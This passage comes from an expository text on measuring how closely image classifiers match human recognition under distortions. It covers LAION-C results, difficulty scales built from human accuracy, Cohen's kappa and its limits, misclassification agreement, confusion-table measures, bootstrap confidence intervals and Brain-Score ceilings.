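| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
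| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

The best model overall was EVA-G, a very large classifier. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both better than the average person but worse than the best. ResNet-50, a standard network of the 2010s, did far worse than people on every distortion, much as similar networks had in 2018.

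The models' lead comes almost entirely from the last three distortions. By contrast, on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person and the best model score within five percentage points of each other. At the highest strength of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

Geometric Shapes and Stickers hide over 60% of the object at the lowest strength and over 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason models do so well on these distortions is that they use whatever background remains visible between the stickers. An observer who notices a patch of water, for example, can guess "boat" or "fish" without seeing the object.

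The other possible reason is that some models, including EVA-G, learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The Stickers scores support this, since the four classifiers trained this way took the top four places among the 16. But two of those four scored below 12% on Geometric Shapes, so such training can't be the whole explanation. If it does help, it also weakens the claim that these distortions are new to the models, because those trained this way have had a lot of practice with photographs that have pieces missing, even if they may never have seen one covered in stickers.

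LAION-C also separates models more clearly than older tests. Across nine models trained on LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common OOD sets. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Leaving ties aside, this means the two benchmarks ranked about 17% of model pairs in opposite orders.

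#### Can anyone solve these images?

Low scores on a very strong distortion may only mean that nothing recognisable is left. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model, pretrained on LAION, on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic. Even at the highest strength of Vertical Lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90%.

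Most of the images thus contain enough information for a correct answer, though a person may not be able to use it. The exceptions are the strongest Mosaic images, on which the model's accuracy was 47.7% after the extra training, and especially the strongest Stickers images, on which it was 14.3%. However, the paper's figures for two distortions are inconsistent. Its summary puts the model's accuracy on Geometric Shapes before the extra training at 64.4%, but the results for the five strengths average only about 12%. For Stickers, the summary gives 24.6%, but the average is about 45%. It would be wise to rerun the test before relying on these figures.

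The experiment also shows that a benchmark like this can easily lose its purpose, since some extra training made six deliberately strange distortions mostly easy for models to handle. Li and colleagues therefore ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

#### Errors on LAION-C

The group also measured error consistency (kappa), the agreement between two observers on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between models and people, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's appendix, but from 0 to 0.4 in the main text. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

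That may well be right, but LAION-C, though a good test of accuracy, lacks the data to show how far the models' errors are from human ones. As in the 2018 experiments, every participant saw different images, so nobody can work out how well two people would agree. A kappa of 0.45 between a model and a person would be low if people agreed with each other at 0.8, but impressive if they agreed at 0.5.

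### Measuring difficulty by what people can recognise

The strengths of different distortions have no common unit, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a blur of 5 pixels is worse than 10% contrast. Judging by eye is not much better. In *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Kumar, 2026), the average person correctly answered only 60.2% of four-choice questions about distortions in images.

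How severe a distortion looks to people is also a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of distortion and strength. Mild distortions that displaced parts of the image often reduced accuracy more than severe changes in colour or brightness. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points on one set of questions.

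Xu and colleagues propose measuring every condition by how much it lowers human accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 sets in model-vs-human. Their measure is a version of Glass's delta, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the reference group.

Accuracy itself is awkward for this purpose, because people's scores on clear images bunch up just below 100%. So the group first turned each person's accuracy a into a logit,

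logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which is 0 at 50% and stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%. The score for a condition is then

Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation of the logits without it.

The reference is 28 accuracies, from four people in each of seven undistorted conditions. Their logits have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% correct, and a standard deviation of 0.28.

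Suppose four people look at images with a new distortion and get 80%, 75%, 75% and 70% right (these numbers are invented). Their logits are 1.39, 1.10, 1.10 and 0.85, with a mean of 1.11. The score is (1.11 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. If all four had scored 50%, the score would be about −7.6, and if they had been guessing among 16 categories, about −17. Dividing by the reference group's standard deviation keeps the unit the same for all conditions. Dividing by the spread within each condition instead would make a distortion that affected some people much more than others look milder than it was.

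Researchers can use these scores to match the difficulty of conditions that look very different. For example, a blur of 5 pixels, high-pass filtering at 1 pixel and Eidolon I at its fourth strength are about equally hard for people.

#### Four groups of conditions

The group then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves described them best, and each became a difficulty group.

| Group | How people do | Model families with the most human-like errors |
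|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted images | Not ranked |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far-OOD | Much worse, but above chance | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than chance | Excluded |

The extreme group is the 11 conditions in which people were not reliably better than chance. Xu and colleagues drop them because people who can't recognise anything have to guess, and their guesses don't agree with each other. If a model fails to match these guesses, that is not evidence that it sees differently from people. Including these conditions in the average pulls every model's agreement with people towards zero and hides differences between models.

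The 2021 benchmark is stricter, since it drops every condition with human accuracy below 20%. Nine conditions, including 3% contrast and 180 degrees of phase noise, fall between the two cut-offs. People do better than chance in these conditions, but most of their answers are wrong and many are probably guesses. The stricter rule seems safer for comparing errors. A developer who only wants to measure accuracy has no reason to drop any of these images.

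Grouping by difficulty also fits the human data better than grouping by type of distortion. The categories people confused were more alike within a difficulty group than within a type of distortion (the standardised difference was 0.60 for difficulty and 0.16 for type). Some of this may be due to chance, since people make few errors on the easier images, which leaves little to compare.

#### How the ranking of models changes

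Xu and colleagues applied the scale to 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and VGG, pass the same small filters over the whole image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from images together with text.

For each model and condition, the group averaged two chance-corrected measures: error consistency, and how often the model and a person gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They divided this average by the same average between people, so a value of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

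In the near-OOD group, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers. In the far-OOD group, the errors of vision-language models and vision transformers were more human-like than those of convolutional networks. These differences were all statistically significant. One sentence in the paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the detailed results clearly support the order given here. With mild distortions, vision transformers had higher error consistency than convolutional networks only for blur. With strong distortions, convolutional networks generally had the lowest error consistency, which fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise.

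Averaging over all distortion strengths would have hidden this reversal. Readers might have concluded that the two families model human vision about equally well, when each is better at a different level of difficulty.

It is less clear that the networks' design is responsible. The convolutional networks were all older models trained on the standard ImageNet set, while the vision-language models were trained on far more data. The group labelled "vision transformers" also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on more data than most of the others in that group. Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training.

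The scale rests on only four people per condition, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. With more time, some far-OOD images might become near-OOD. The far-OOD group is also loosely defined because few conditions fall into it. Despite its name, the scale measures how hard images are for people, not how unfamiliar they are to a model, so strong blur counts as far-OOD even for a model trained on millions of blurred pictures.

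To provide both kinds of information, a benchmark needs distortions that are unlikely to be in models' training data, and human responses to the same photographs with and without those distortions. LAION-C nearly meets these requirements, but its participants saw undistorted images only in a practice block of 45, which is a limited basis for comparison.

### What an average over distortions depends on

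Every benchmark of this kind is limited to distortions that somebody thought of and found interesting. Li and colleagues started with a larger pool, found that models coped well with the simpler distortions, and chose challenging ones. Choosing distortions for their difficulty makes sense if the aim is to leave room for improvement, but the resulting scores don't estimate how a model would do on new distortions in general.

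The choice of distortions can decide whether people or machines score higher, even when the models and people stay the same. Averaged over all six LAION-C distortions, EVA-G beats the best person by 67.5% to 55.2%. If the benchmark had contained only Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person would have won by 64.0% to 57.7%. With only the other three, EVA-G would have won by 77.2% to 46.5%.

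Weighting every distortion set equally is also a choice. In model-vs-human, converting a photograph to greyscale counts as much as all five scored strengths of uniform noise together. The three eidolon sets, which are variations on one idea, make up 18% of the total, while ordinary blur makes up 6%. Few people who build cameras for cars would choose these weights. A vision scientist might not either, because results differ between sets. In 2021, more accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets.

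No set of weights would suit everyone, but some precautions are easy to take. A benchmark can report the result for each distortion alongside the average, and its builder can check whether the ranking of models changes when any one distortion is left out. For a particular use, it makes more sense to weight distortions by how often they will occur and how much harm an error would do. Researchers can also let a computer make part of the choice by searching for images on which models disagree.

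## Comparing errors image by image

Suppose two observers, A and B, look at the same 160 noisy photographs and each names 120 of the objects correctly. Both are 75% accurate, whether A's 40 errors fall on the same photographs as B's, on entirely different ones, or on some of the same ones. To find out which, we have to count the photographs that both observers got wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
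|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 120 | 40 | 160 |

Half of A's errors are on photographs that B also gets wrong. Whether that is a lot depends on how much overlap we would expect by chance.

### From accuracy to kappa

The model-vs-human benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues has three measures of how closely a model matches people, and it ranks models by their average place on all three. The simplest is the accuracy difference. For one person h, one model m and one condition, it is

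(accuracy of h − accuracy of m)².

For A and B it would be 0. Because the gap is squared, a gap of 40 percentage points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 4. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that beats people by 10 points gets the same penalty as one that trails them by 10.

Observed consistency is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong:

p_obs = (both right + both wrong) / all images.

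For A and B this is 120/160, or 0.75. That sounds like good agreement, but most of it comes for free. Two unconnected observers with 75% accuracy would both be right on 56.25% of the images and both wrong on 6.25%. For accuracies p_a and p_b, chance agreement is

p_exp = p_a p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b),

which is 0.625 here. If both observers were 95% accurate, they would agree on at least 90% of the images even if their errors never coincided.

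Error consistency takes out the part due to chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

For A and B it is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters, and psychologists and medical researchers still use it that way. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it to the right and wrong answers of people and networks.

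Each observer should see the images in a different random order. If everyone saw the same images last, when they were tired, those images would seem harder than they are.

The benchmark calculates kappa separately for every condition and every person. It then averages over conditions, over people and finally over image sets. Pooling the conditions first would inflate the result. Suppose two observers are both 95% accurate under mild noise and 25% accurate under strong noise, and their errors are independent within each condition. Kappa is then 0 in each condition. But pooling equal numbers of images from the two conditions gives a kappa of 0.51, only because both observers fail more often on the noisier images.

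Other groups have combined human responses differently. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues had only one human response per image, so they compared each model with a single list of everyone's responses, whose errors mix the habits of many people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared models with the share of ten people who got each image right. This choice made little difference, since the result for each of their 45 models was within 0.013 of the average of ten separate comparisons.

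### What the two accuracies allow

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 50% of 160 images and a model is right on 90%. Their errors overlap as much as possible if the person fails on every image that the model fails on.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
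| **Total** | 144 | 16 | 160 |

The model and the person agree on 96 images, or 60%, and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. This is the highest kappa possible given how many images each gets right, because the model is right on 64 more images than the person, so they must disagree on at least 64.

In general, two observers must disagree on at least |p_a − p_b| of the images, which gives an upper limit of

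κ_max = 1 − |p_a − p_b| / (1 − p_exp).

Kappa can therefore reach 1 only if the accuracies are equal. The lower limit is

κ_min = (|p_a + p_b − 1| − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

The lowest possible kappa for A and B is −0.33, which they would reach if their errors never coincided. A kappa of −1 requires both observers to be right half the time, each on the images the other gets wrong. Equal accuracies therefore allow every value from −1 to 1 only when both are 50%, although Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that equal accuracies are enough.

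Kappa is always 0 when exactly one observer is perfect. If the model makes no errors, it agrees with the person on exactly those images that the person gets right, so p_obs equals the person's accuracy p_a. Chance agreement is p_a × 1 + (1 − p_a) × 0, which is also p_a, and the numerator vanishes. Athreya and Malladi rewrite kappa in a way that makes the reason easier to see:

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − p_exp).

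Here m is 1 for each image the model gets right and 0 for the others, p is the share of people who get the image right, and the covariance measures how much m and p rise and fall together. A perfect model has the same m for every image, so the covariance is zero and the model gets the same kappa as one whose errors fall at random. If both observers are perfect, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

These limits affect comparisons between people and models. People's accuracies tend to be close together, which allows a high kappa, while many models in the 2021 benchmark were far more or less accurate than people in the same condition. Klein and colleagues point out that person–person kappas should be higher for this reason alone. Dividing a model's kappa by the person–person value, as some studies do, doesn't correct for this difference. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using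 decision variable correlation* (2025) raises the related worry that the errors of models trained on large, varied datasets may look more human-like partly because these models are more accurate on unfamiliar images.

Any correction for this has drawbacks. Conditions in which a model's accuracy is far from people's could be dropped, but then each model would be tested on different conditions. In 2020, Veli Safak proposed rescaling kappa between its limits, which would give the model and person in the table above the highest possible score. But if the model made only one error in 160 images, the rescaled score would be either the lowest or the highest possible, depending on whether the person also got that image wrong. It is safer to report both accuracies with every kappa, along with the highest kappa they allow.

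### Kappa as a share of copied results

Klein and colleagues also found a more concrete way to read kappa. Imagine that B copies A's result on a share c of the images and works independently on the rest. Copying a result means being right when A is right and wrong when A is wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. For right and wrong results, their formula becomes

κ = c × 2p_a(1 − p_a) / (1 − p_exp).

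If both observers are equally accurate, as A and B are, the fraction is 1 and kappa is the share of copied results. With a kappa of 0.33, B would copy A on about 53 of the 160 images. On the other 107, they would agree by chance 62.5% of the time, or on about 67 images. These add up to the 120 agreements in the first table.

The fraction is also 1 if A is right exactly half the time, whatever B's accuracy. When models differ in accuracy, Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend comparing them with people on images that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of human results that each model copies.

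Choosing images of medium difficulty makes kappa easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high kappa can be, as the person at 50% and the model at 90% show. Half of the results that the model copies are wrong, and it can be wrong on only 10% of all images, so it can copy at most 20% of the person's results. On 160 images, it would copy 32 results, 16 of them wrong, and would have to get the other 128 images right. Kappa is then 0.2, as before. A model with 50% accuracy and a kappa of 0.2 also copies 20% of the results, but it could have copied all of them.

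The share of results copied at a given kappa also depends on who copies whom. If the person copied the model instead, a kappa of 0.2 would mean copying 56% of the results. Copying cannot describe kappas below zero, because the share copied cannot be negative.

### People and networks in the 2020 study

Geirhos and colleagues were the first to apply the measure to people and networks. They used human responses to three sets of images that later went into model-vs-human: silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Ten people responded to each set. They also used two people's responses to ordinary photographs. The networks were 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, plus one inspired by the brain.

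That network, CORnet-S, is recurrent: it sends signals through some of its layers several times. At the time, it had the best results on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with the brain activity and behaviour of primates. If a brain-like design led to human-like errors, it should have shown up here. These are the average kappas on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture:

| Pair | Kappa |
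|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50, an ordinary feedforward network, or the 2012 network AlexNet did. Any two people agreed with each other more than CORnet-S agreed with any person. CORnet-S made largely the same errors as ResNet-50. It had previously done well on the image-difficulty measure of Rajalingham and colleagues, so a good result on one comparison of errors does not guarantee a good result on another.

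Networks also agreed with each other more than people did on the silhouettes and edge drawings. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on edge drawings, though one has 121 layers and the other 18. This agreement makes voting among several such networks less useful for catching errors, because voting works best when they fail on different images.

The study concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. But the low kappas on the conflict pictures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because kappa cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. An answer on these pictures counts as right if it names the shape, which people do far more often than ResNet-50. If people were right 80% of the time and ResNet-50 20%, for example, kappa could not exceed 0.12, and 0.068 would be more than half of the maximum. The kappa of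 0.711 between the two networks is more informative, since it could not have been that high if their accuracies differed greatly.

Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. People averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which puts the cap at about 0.56 for a typical pair. Silhouettes were also the only images on which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors. Edge drawings and conflict pictures showed no such trend. On ordinary photographs the trend was reversed, but that result comes from only two people, and everyone was about 96% accurate, so there were few errors to compare.

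By 2026, the best models agreed with people on silhouettes about as well as people agreed with each other. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the 160 silhouettes, using the responses of the same ten people. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, though single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four reached a kappa of 0.489. All four were commercial models that answer in text. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, and the highest values lay between 0.54 and 0.59. The most typical person scored 0.616 against the other nine, so these models agreed with the group about as well as its more typical members did. The intervals around these values are wide because the test used only 80 images. The other 30 models with above-human accuracy had a median kappa that was 78% of the average between two people.

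### Which wrong answer they give

On 20 of their 160 images, A and B are both wrong. Kappa counts all 20 as agreement, whether both call a cat a dog or one calls it a dog and the other an oven. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compares a system that mistakes bears for cats with one that mistakes them for books. The two could have the same accuracy and fail on the same images, but most people would find the first more sensible.

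Their misclassification agreement looks only at the images that both observers get wrong:

MA = (q_obs − q_exp) / (1 − q_exp).

Here q_obs is the share of these images on which both give the same wrong answer. The chance level q_exp is the sum, over all categories, of the share of A's answers that went to that category times the share of B's answers that did.

Suppose A and B give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 images, so q_obs is 0.6. If both spread their answers about evenly over 16 categories, q_exp is about 0.06 and MA is about 0.57. If instead both answer "bottle" on 14 of the 20 images and give each of the same six other answers once, q_exp is 0.505 and MA falls to 0.19. MA is therefore low when two networks agree mainly because both often give the same answer.

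Error consistency and misclassification agreement can differ a lot. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that at 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well on which images they could recognise but hardly at all on their wrong answers to the rest, as we would expect if they were guessing. Error consistency between people was similar under mild noise and mild blur, but their wrong answers agreed much more under noise. Apparently, some noisy pictures look like the same wrong object to everyone. The 2024 study found that, on photographs restyled as paintings, most pairs of models agreed more on their wrong answers than pairs of people did. Error consistency did not show this difference.

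Misclassification agreement is least reliable when observers are very accurate, because both are wrong on only a few images, or on none if one observer is perfect. Those few images are also the hardest in the set.

One can also apply kappa to the answers, counting how often two observers give the same one, right or wrong. The usual correction for chance works poorly here because, in a balanced test with 16 categories, it sets expected agreement at only 1 image in 16. Two independent observers with 95% accuracy would therefore get a kappa of about 0.9 just because both are usually right. According to Klein and colleagues, Shashwat Goel and others solved this problem in 2025, in work on language models, by adjusting chance agreement for accuracy.

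A simple way to estimate chance agreement is to assume that errors spread evenly over the other 15 categories, which gives 0.567 for A and B. The resulting kappa would be 0.13 if they never gave the same wrong answer and 0.42 if they always did when both were wrong, while their error consistency is 0.33 in both cases. This kappa uses all 160 images and combines both kinds of agreement in one number, so you can't tell from it alone which kind is responsible.

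### Comparing confusions when the images differ

All the image-level measures require both observers to see the same images, but comparing confusion tables does not. These tables record how often an observer gave each answer for each true category, and researchers have published many of them for experiments whose individual responses are no longer available.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with people on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. One measure compared how many errors fell on each true category, such as cats or trucks. Vision transformers were more human-like than a ResNet by this measure and by error consistency. When the comparison used all 240 combinations of a true category and a wrong answer, the ResNet was more human-like. These results are compatible because a network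 can get the same categories wrong as people do but mistake them for different things.

Class-level error divergence, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the wrong answers within each true category. For category i, let π_i be the shares of an observer's wrong answers that went to each of the other categories. Then

CLED = Σ w_i × JSD(π_i of A, π_i of B).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of shares are from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. If A misreads trucks only as cars and B only as boats, the divergence for trucks is 1. In the 2026 version, the weight w_i is the category's share of all errors. The 2024 version used the number of errors instead, which makes the total grow with every extra error, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

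This measure can compare people's errors under blur with their errors under noise, because the images can differ. It can't show whether two observers misread the same trucks. It also needs many errors. To avoid problems with empty cells, Xu and colleagues add half an imaginary error to each of the 16 possible answers, or eight per true category. In the 160-image example, each observer makes only 2.5 real errors per category, so the imaginary errors would outnumber the real ones three to one and make almost any two observers look alike.

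### Confusions that run one way

Confusion tables also show direction. An observer may call 12% of cats dogs, but only 4% of dogs cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* measures such imbalances in the human and network responses from 2018. With C_ij as the share of images of category i that got answer j, it defines two quantities:

- **Breadth** is the share of the 120 pairs of categories for which C_ij and C_ji differ at all.
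- **Strength** is the average size of the difference, |C_ij − C_ji|, among those pairs.

People had many slight imbalances (breadth 0.712, strength 0.042), whereas the networks had fewer but much stronger ones (breadth 0.535, strength 0.141). This fits the drift towards "bottle" and "dog" in the early experiments, because a network that calls half of all cats dogs but never calls a dog a cat has a large imbalance. The most common wrong answer also changed more from one distortion to another in networks than in people.

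The difference in strength is the more reliable result. Each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the standard networks and those trained on a broad range of distortions were between 0.121 and 0.154. Breadth is less reliable because it counts even the smallest difference and so rises with the number of responses. Individuals had lower breadth than the pooled group, which the paper attributes to their smaller number of trials.

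The paper also combines breadth and strength into an overall asymmetry score. Networks trained on one distortion or on a mixture of noises matched people on this score, though for a different reason. Their imbalances were as weak as people's or weaker, but covered only 50% to 58% of the pairs.

Good error consistency did not guarantee human-like confusions either. In the paper, the newer models that the model-vs-human benchmark ranks as most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. Both figures pool all strengths of each distortion to get enough errors.

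Breadth and strength describe one observer at a time, however. Two observers could match on both even if one took cats for dogs and the other took trucks for ovens. The paper also relates one-way confusions to how much information about the true category an observer's answers preserve, but in the measured data most of that relation disappeared after controlling for accuracy. (In that part of the paper, κ stands for the curvature of a graph and has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.)

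### How much data each measure has to work with

The more detailed a measure of the errors is, the fewer observations it has for each detail. The table shows how many of the 160 images shown to A and B remain for each measure.

| Measure | What it needs | What A and B provide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Two accuracies | 160 images | Which images they get wrong |
| Error consistency | Right or wrong for each image, same images | 160 images | Which wrong answers they give |
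| Misclassification agreement | Every answer, same images | 20 shared errors | Whether they fail on the same images |
| Kappa on the answers | Every answer, same images | 160 images | Whether they agree on right or wrong answers |
| Class-level error divergence | A confusion table for each | 40 errors each, across 16 categories | Whether they misread the same images |
| Breadth and strength | A confusion table for each | 40 errors each, across 240 possible confusions | Whether they confuse the same things |

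For a single condition of this size, error consistency is the most detailed measure that doesn't depend on a few errors or on an assumption about how wrong answers are distributed. Pooling several strengths of a distortion makes confusion tables usable, but it mixes easy images with hard ones.

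## How many trials a comparison needs, and which rankings hold up

The kappa of 0.33 between A and B comes from one set of 160 photographs. Another 160 of the same kind would give a different value, even if neither observer had changed. Ollikka and colleagues and Li and colleagues both reported kappas without saying how much they might vary between sets of photographs. In 2025, Klein and colleagues showed how to calculate this variation and checked which published rankings of models hold up when it is taken into account.

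### Resampling the images

Testing the observers on thousands of new sets of photographs would be too expensive. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, imitates this with the data already collected:

1. Record the results for each image as a pair, such as "A right, B wrong".
2. Draw 160 pairs at random from the 160, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
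3. Calculate kappa for the 160 pairs drawn.
4. Do this several thousand times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the kappas. The range of the others is the 95% confidence interval.

Here are the original results with two draws of the kind a computer might produce.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 |
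| One draw | 94 | 22 | 17 | 27 | 0.41 |
| Another draw | 106 | 19 | 22 | 13 | 0.23 |

The computer must draw A's and B's answers to the same photograph together. If it drew them separately, it would match A's answer to one photograph with B's answer to another, and the kappas would scatter around 0.

For large samples, a formula gives nearly the same interval without resampling. The interval for A and B runs from about 0.17 to 0.50, and with 1,000 images and the same rates of success it would run from 0.27 to 0.40. Many publications use an older formula from Cohen's original article, which gives 0.15 to 0.51 for A and B and 0.26 to 0.40 for 1,000 images. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that statisticians had shown the older formula to be wrong, though the difference here is small. With either formula, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

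The bootstrap can bias kappa downward when observers make very few errors. Suppose A makes only two errors in 40 images. About 13% of the draws will contain neither of them, so A will look perfect and kappa will be 0. These zeros pull the distribution down. Klein and colleagues found this bias in simulations with few trials and accuracies near 0% or 100%.

### Could the overlap be chance?

To test whether a kappa differs significantly from 0, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of observers whose errors are unrelated. For each observer, they pick an accuracy that fits the data (for A, usually between 68% and 81%) and use it to mark each of 160 imaginary images right or wrong at random. They then calculate the pair's kappa. The p-value is the share of simulated pairs with a kappa at least as far from 0 as the real one.

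If A and B were unrelated, 95% of the simulated kappas would lie between about −0.15 and 0.15. A kappa at least 0.33 away from 0 would occur about once in 40,000 simulations, so A and B almost certainly find some of the same images hard. When Klein and colleagues compared a person with CLIP, the highest-ranked model in model-vs-human, the result was significant in most conditions, and kappa was close to 0 in the others.

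A model can pass this test while having little in common with the observer it is compared to. With 1,280 images, the chance range for kappa between two observers with 75% accuracy shrinks to about ±0.05, so a kappa of 0.07 would be significant.

The test also doesn't show which of two models is more human-like. To compare them, one can calculate both models' kappas with the same people on every bootstrap draw and subtract one from the other. If the central 95% of the differences excludes 0, that is evidence that one model is more human-like. Each draw should use the same images for both models, because a draw with many unusually easy or hard images can affect both kappas, and the subtraction removes some of that shared error.

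### The ranking in model-vs-human

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 52 models in the 2021 benchmark, repeating the whole calculation, from single images to final averages, 10,000 times. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

With 52 models in the benchmark's published results, neighbours in the ranking were bound to overlap. Geirhos and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.281 for CLIP and between 0.138 and 0.252 for the other 51 models, 13 of which fall between 0.200 and 0.212. Adding more models would narrow the gaps further without making the measurements any worse.

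Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are indistinguishable, although Klein and colleagues read them that way. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors (the typical size of the chance error), their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. Some pairs with overlapping intervals might therefore differ significantly when tested directly.

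The stability of the whole ranking is more informative. Klein and colleagues ranked the models again for each of the 10,000 draws and compared the result with the original ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88. By the paper's definition, this means a pair has a 94% chance of keeping its order (94% minus 6% is 88%), not the 88% chance the paper reports. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 swap in a typical draw.

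The ranking is stable enough to show that a model near the top makes more human-like errors than one near the bottom, but not that the model in 14th place beats the one in 17th. A new experiment would probably disagree with the published ranking on more than 6% of pairs, because its results would have chance errors of their own.

Results for a single distortion are less certain than the overall average. For example, Klein and colleagues show wide intervals for phase noise, so it would be risky to use these data to pick the most human-like model for one kind of image.

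### Brain-Score

Many people come across these kappas on Brain-Score, a platform that scores models on how well they match measurements of primate vision. According to MIT's *brain score*, the platform began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project there, and researchers can upload models for testing on dozens of datasets. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the vision results as a large table with a row for each model and a column for each measure. Some columns compare a model's internal activity with recordings from four visual areas of the brain (V1, V2, V4 and IT). Others cover behaviour, including error consistency with the people in model-vs-human, and the rest are engineering tests.

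Brain recordings and human answers are both noisy, so even an excellent model can't match them perfectly. Brain-Score divides each raw score by a ceiling, an estimate of the best score the data allow. In an example from Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision.benchmarks*, a raw score of 0.8 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 1. For error consistency, the ceiling is the average kappa between people in the same condition.

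Dividing a model's kappa by the ceiling, which is the agreement between people, does not change the order of the models within one condition, but it does enlarge chance errors. An error of 0.05 in a model's kappa becomes 0.1 when the ceiling is 0.5, and 0.5 when the ceiling is 0.1. An average over conditions therefore gives the most weight to differences between models in the conditions where people agree least, and the ceiling in those conditions is itself uncertain. One function in the published code divides the score by the ceiling but leaves the error estimate unchanged. The error estimate needs the same division, so a kappa of 0.20 ± 0.05 with a ceiling of 0.40 becomes 0.50 ± 0.125.

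Ceilings are also hard to estimate for brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual methods set the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes models look closer to it than they are. One method, for instance, treats lasting differences between people as noise. Human agreement on errors is not a strict limit either, since four models reached or passed it on silhouettes.

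#### What the top 30 look like with intervals

Klein and colleagues also tried to add confidence intervals to Brain-Score's kappas, but nobody had stored the models' answers to individual images. Some of the models were not public, and they considered rerunning the rest excessive. So they multiplied the scores by the ceilings to recover the raw kappas, then used the copying model to simulate answers that would produce them.

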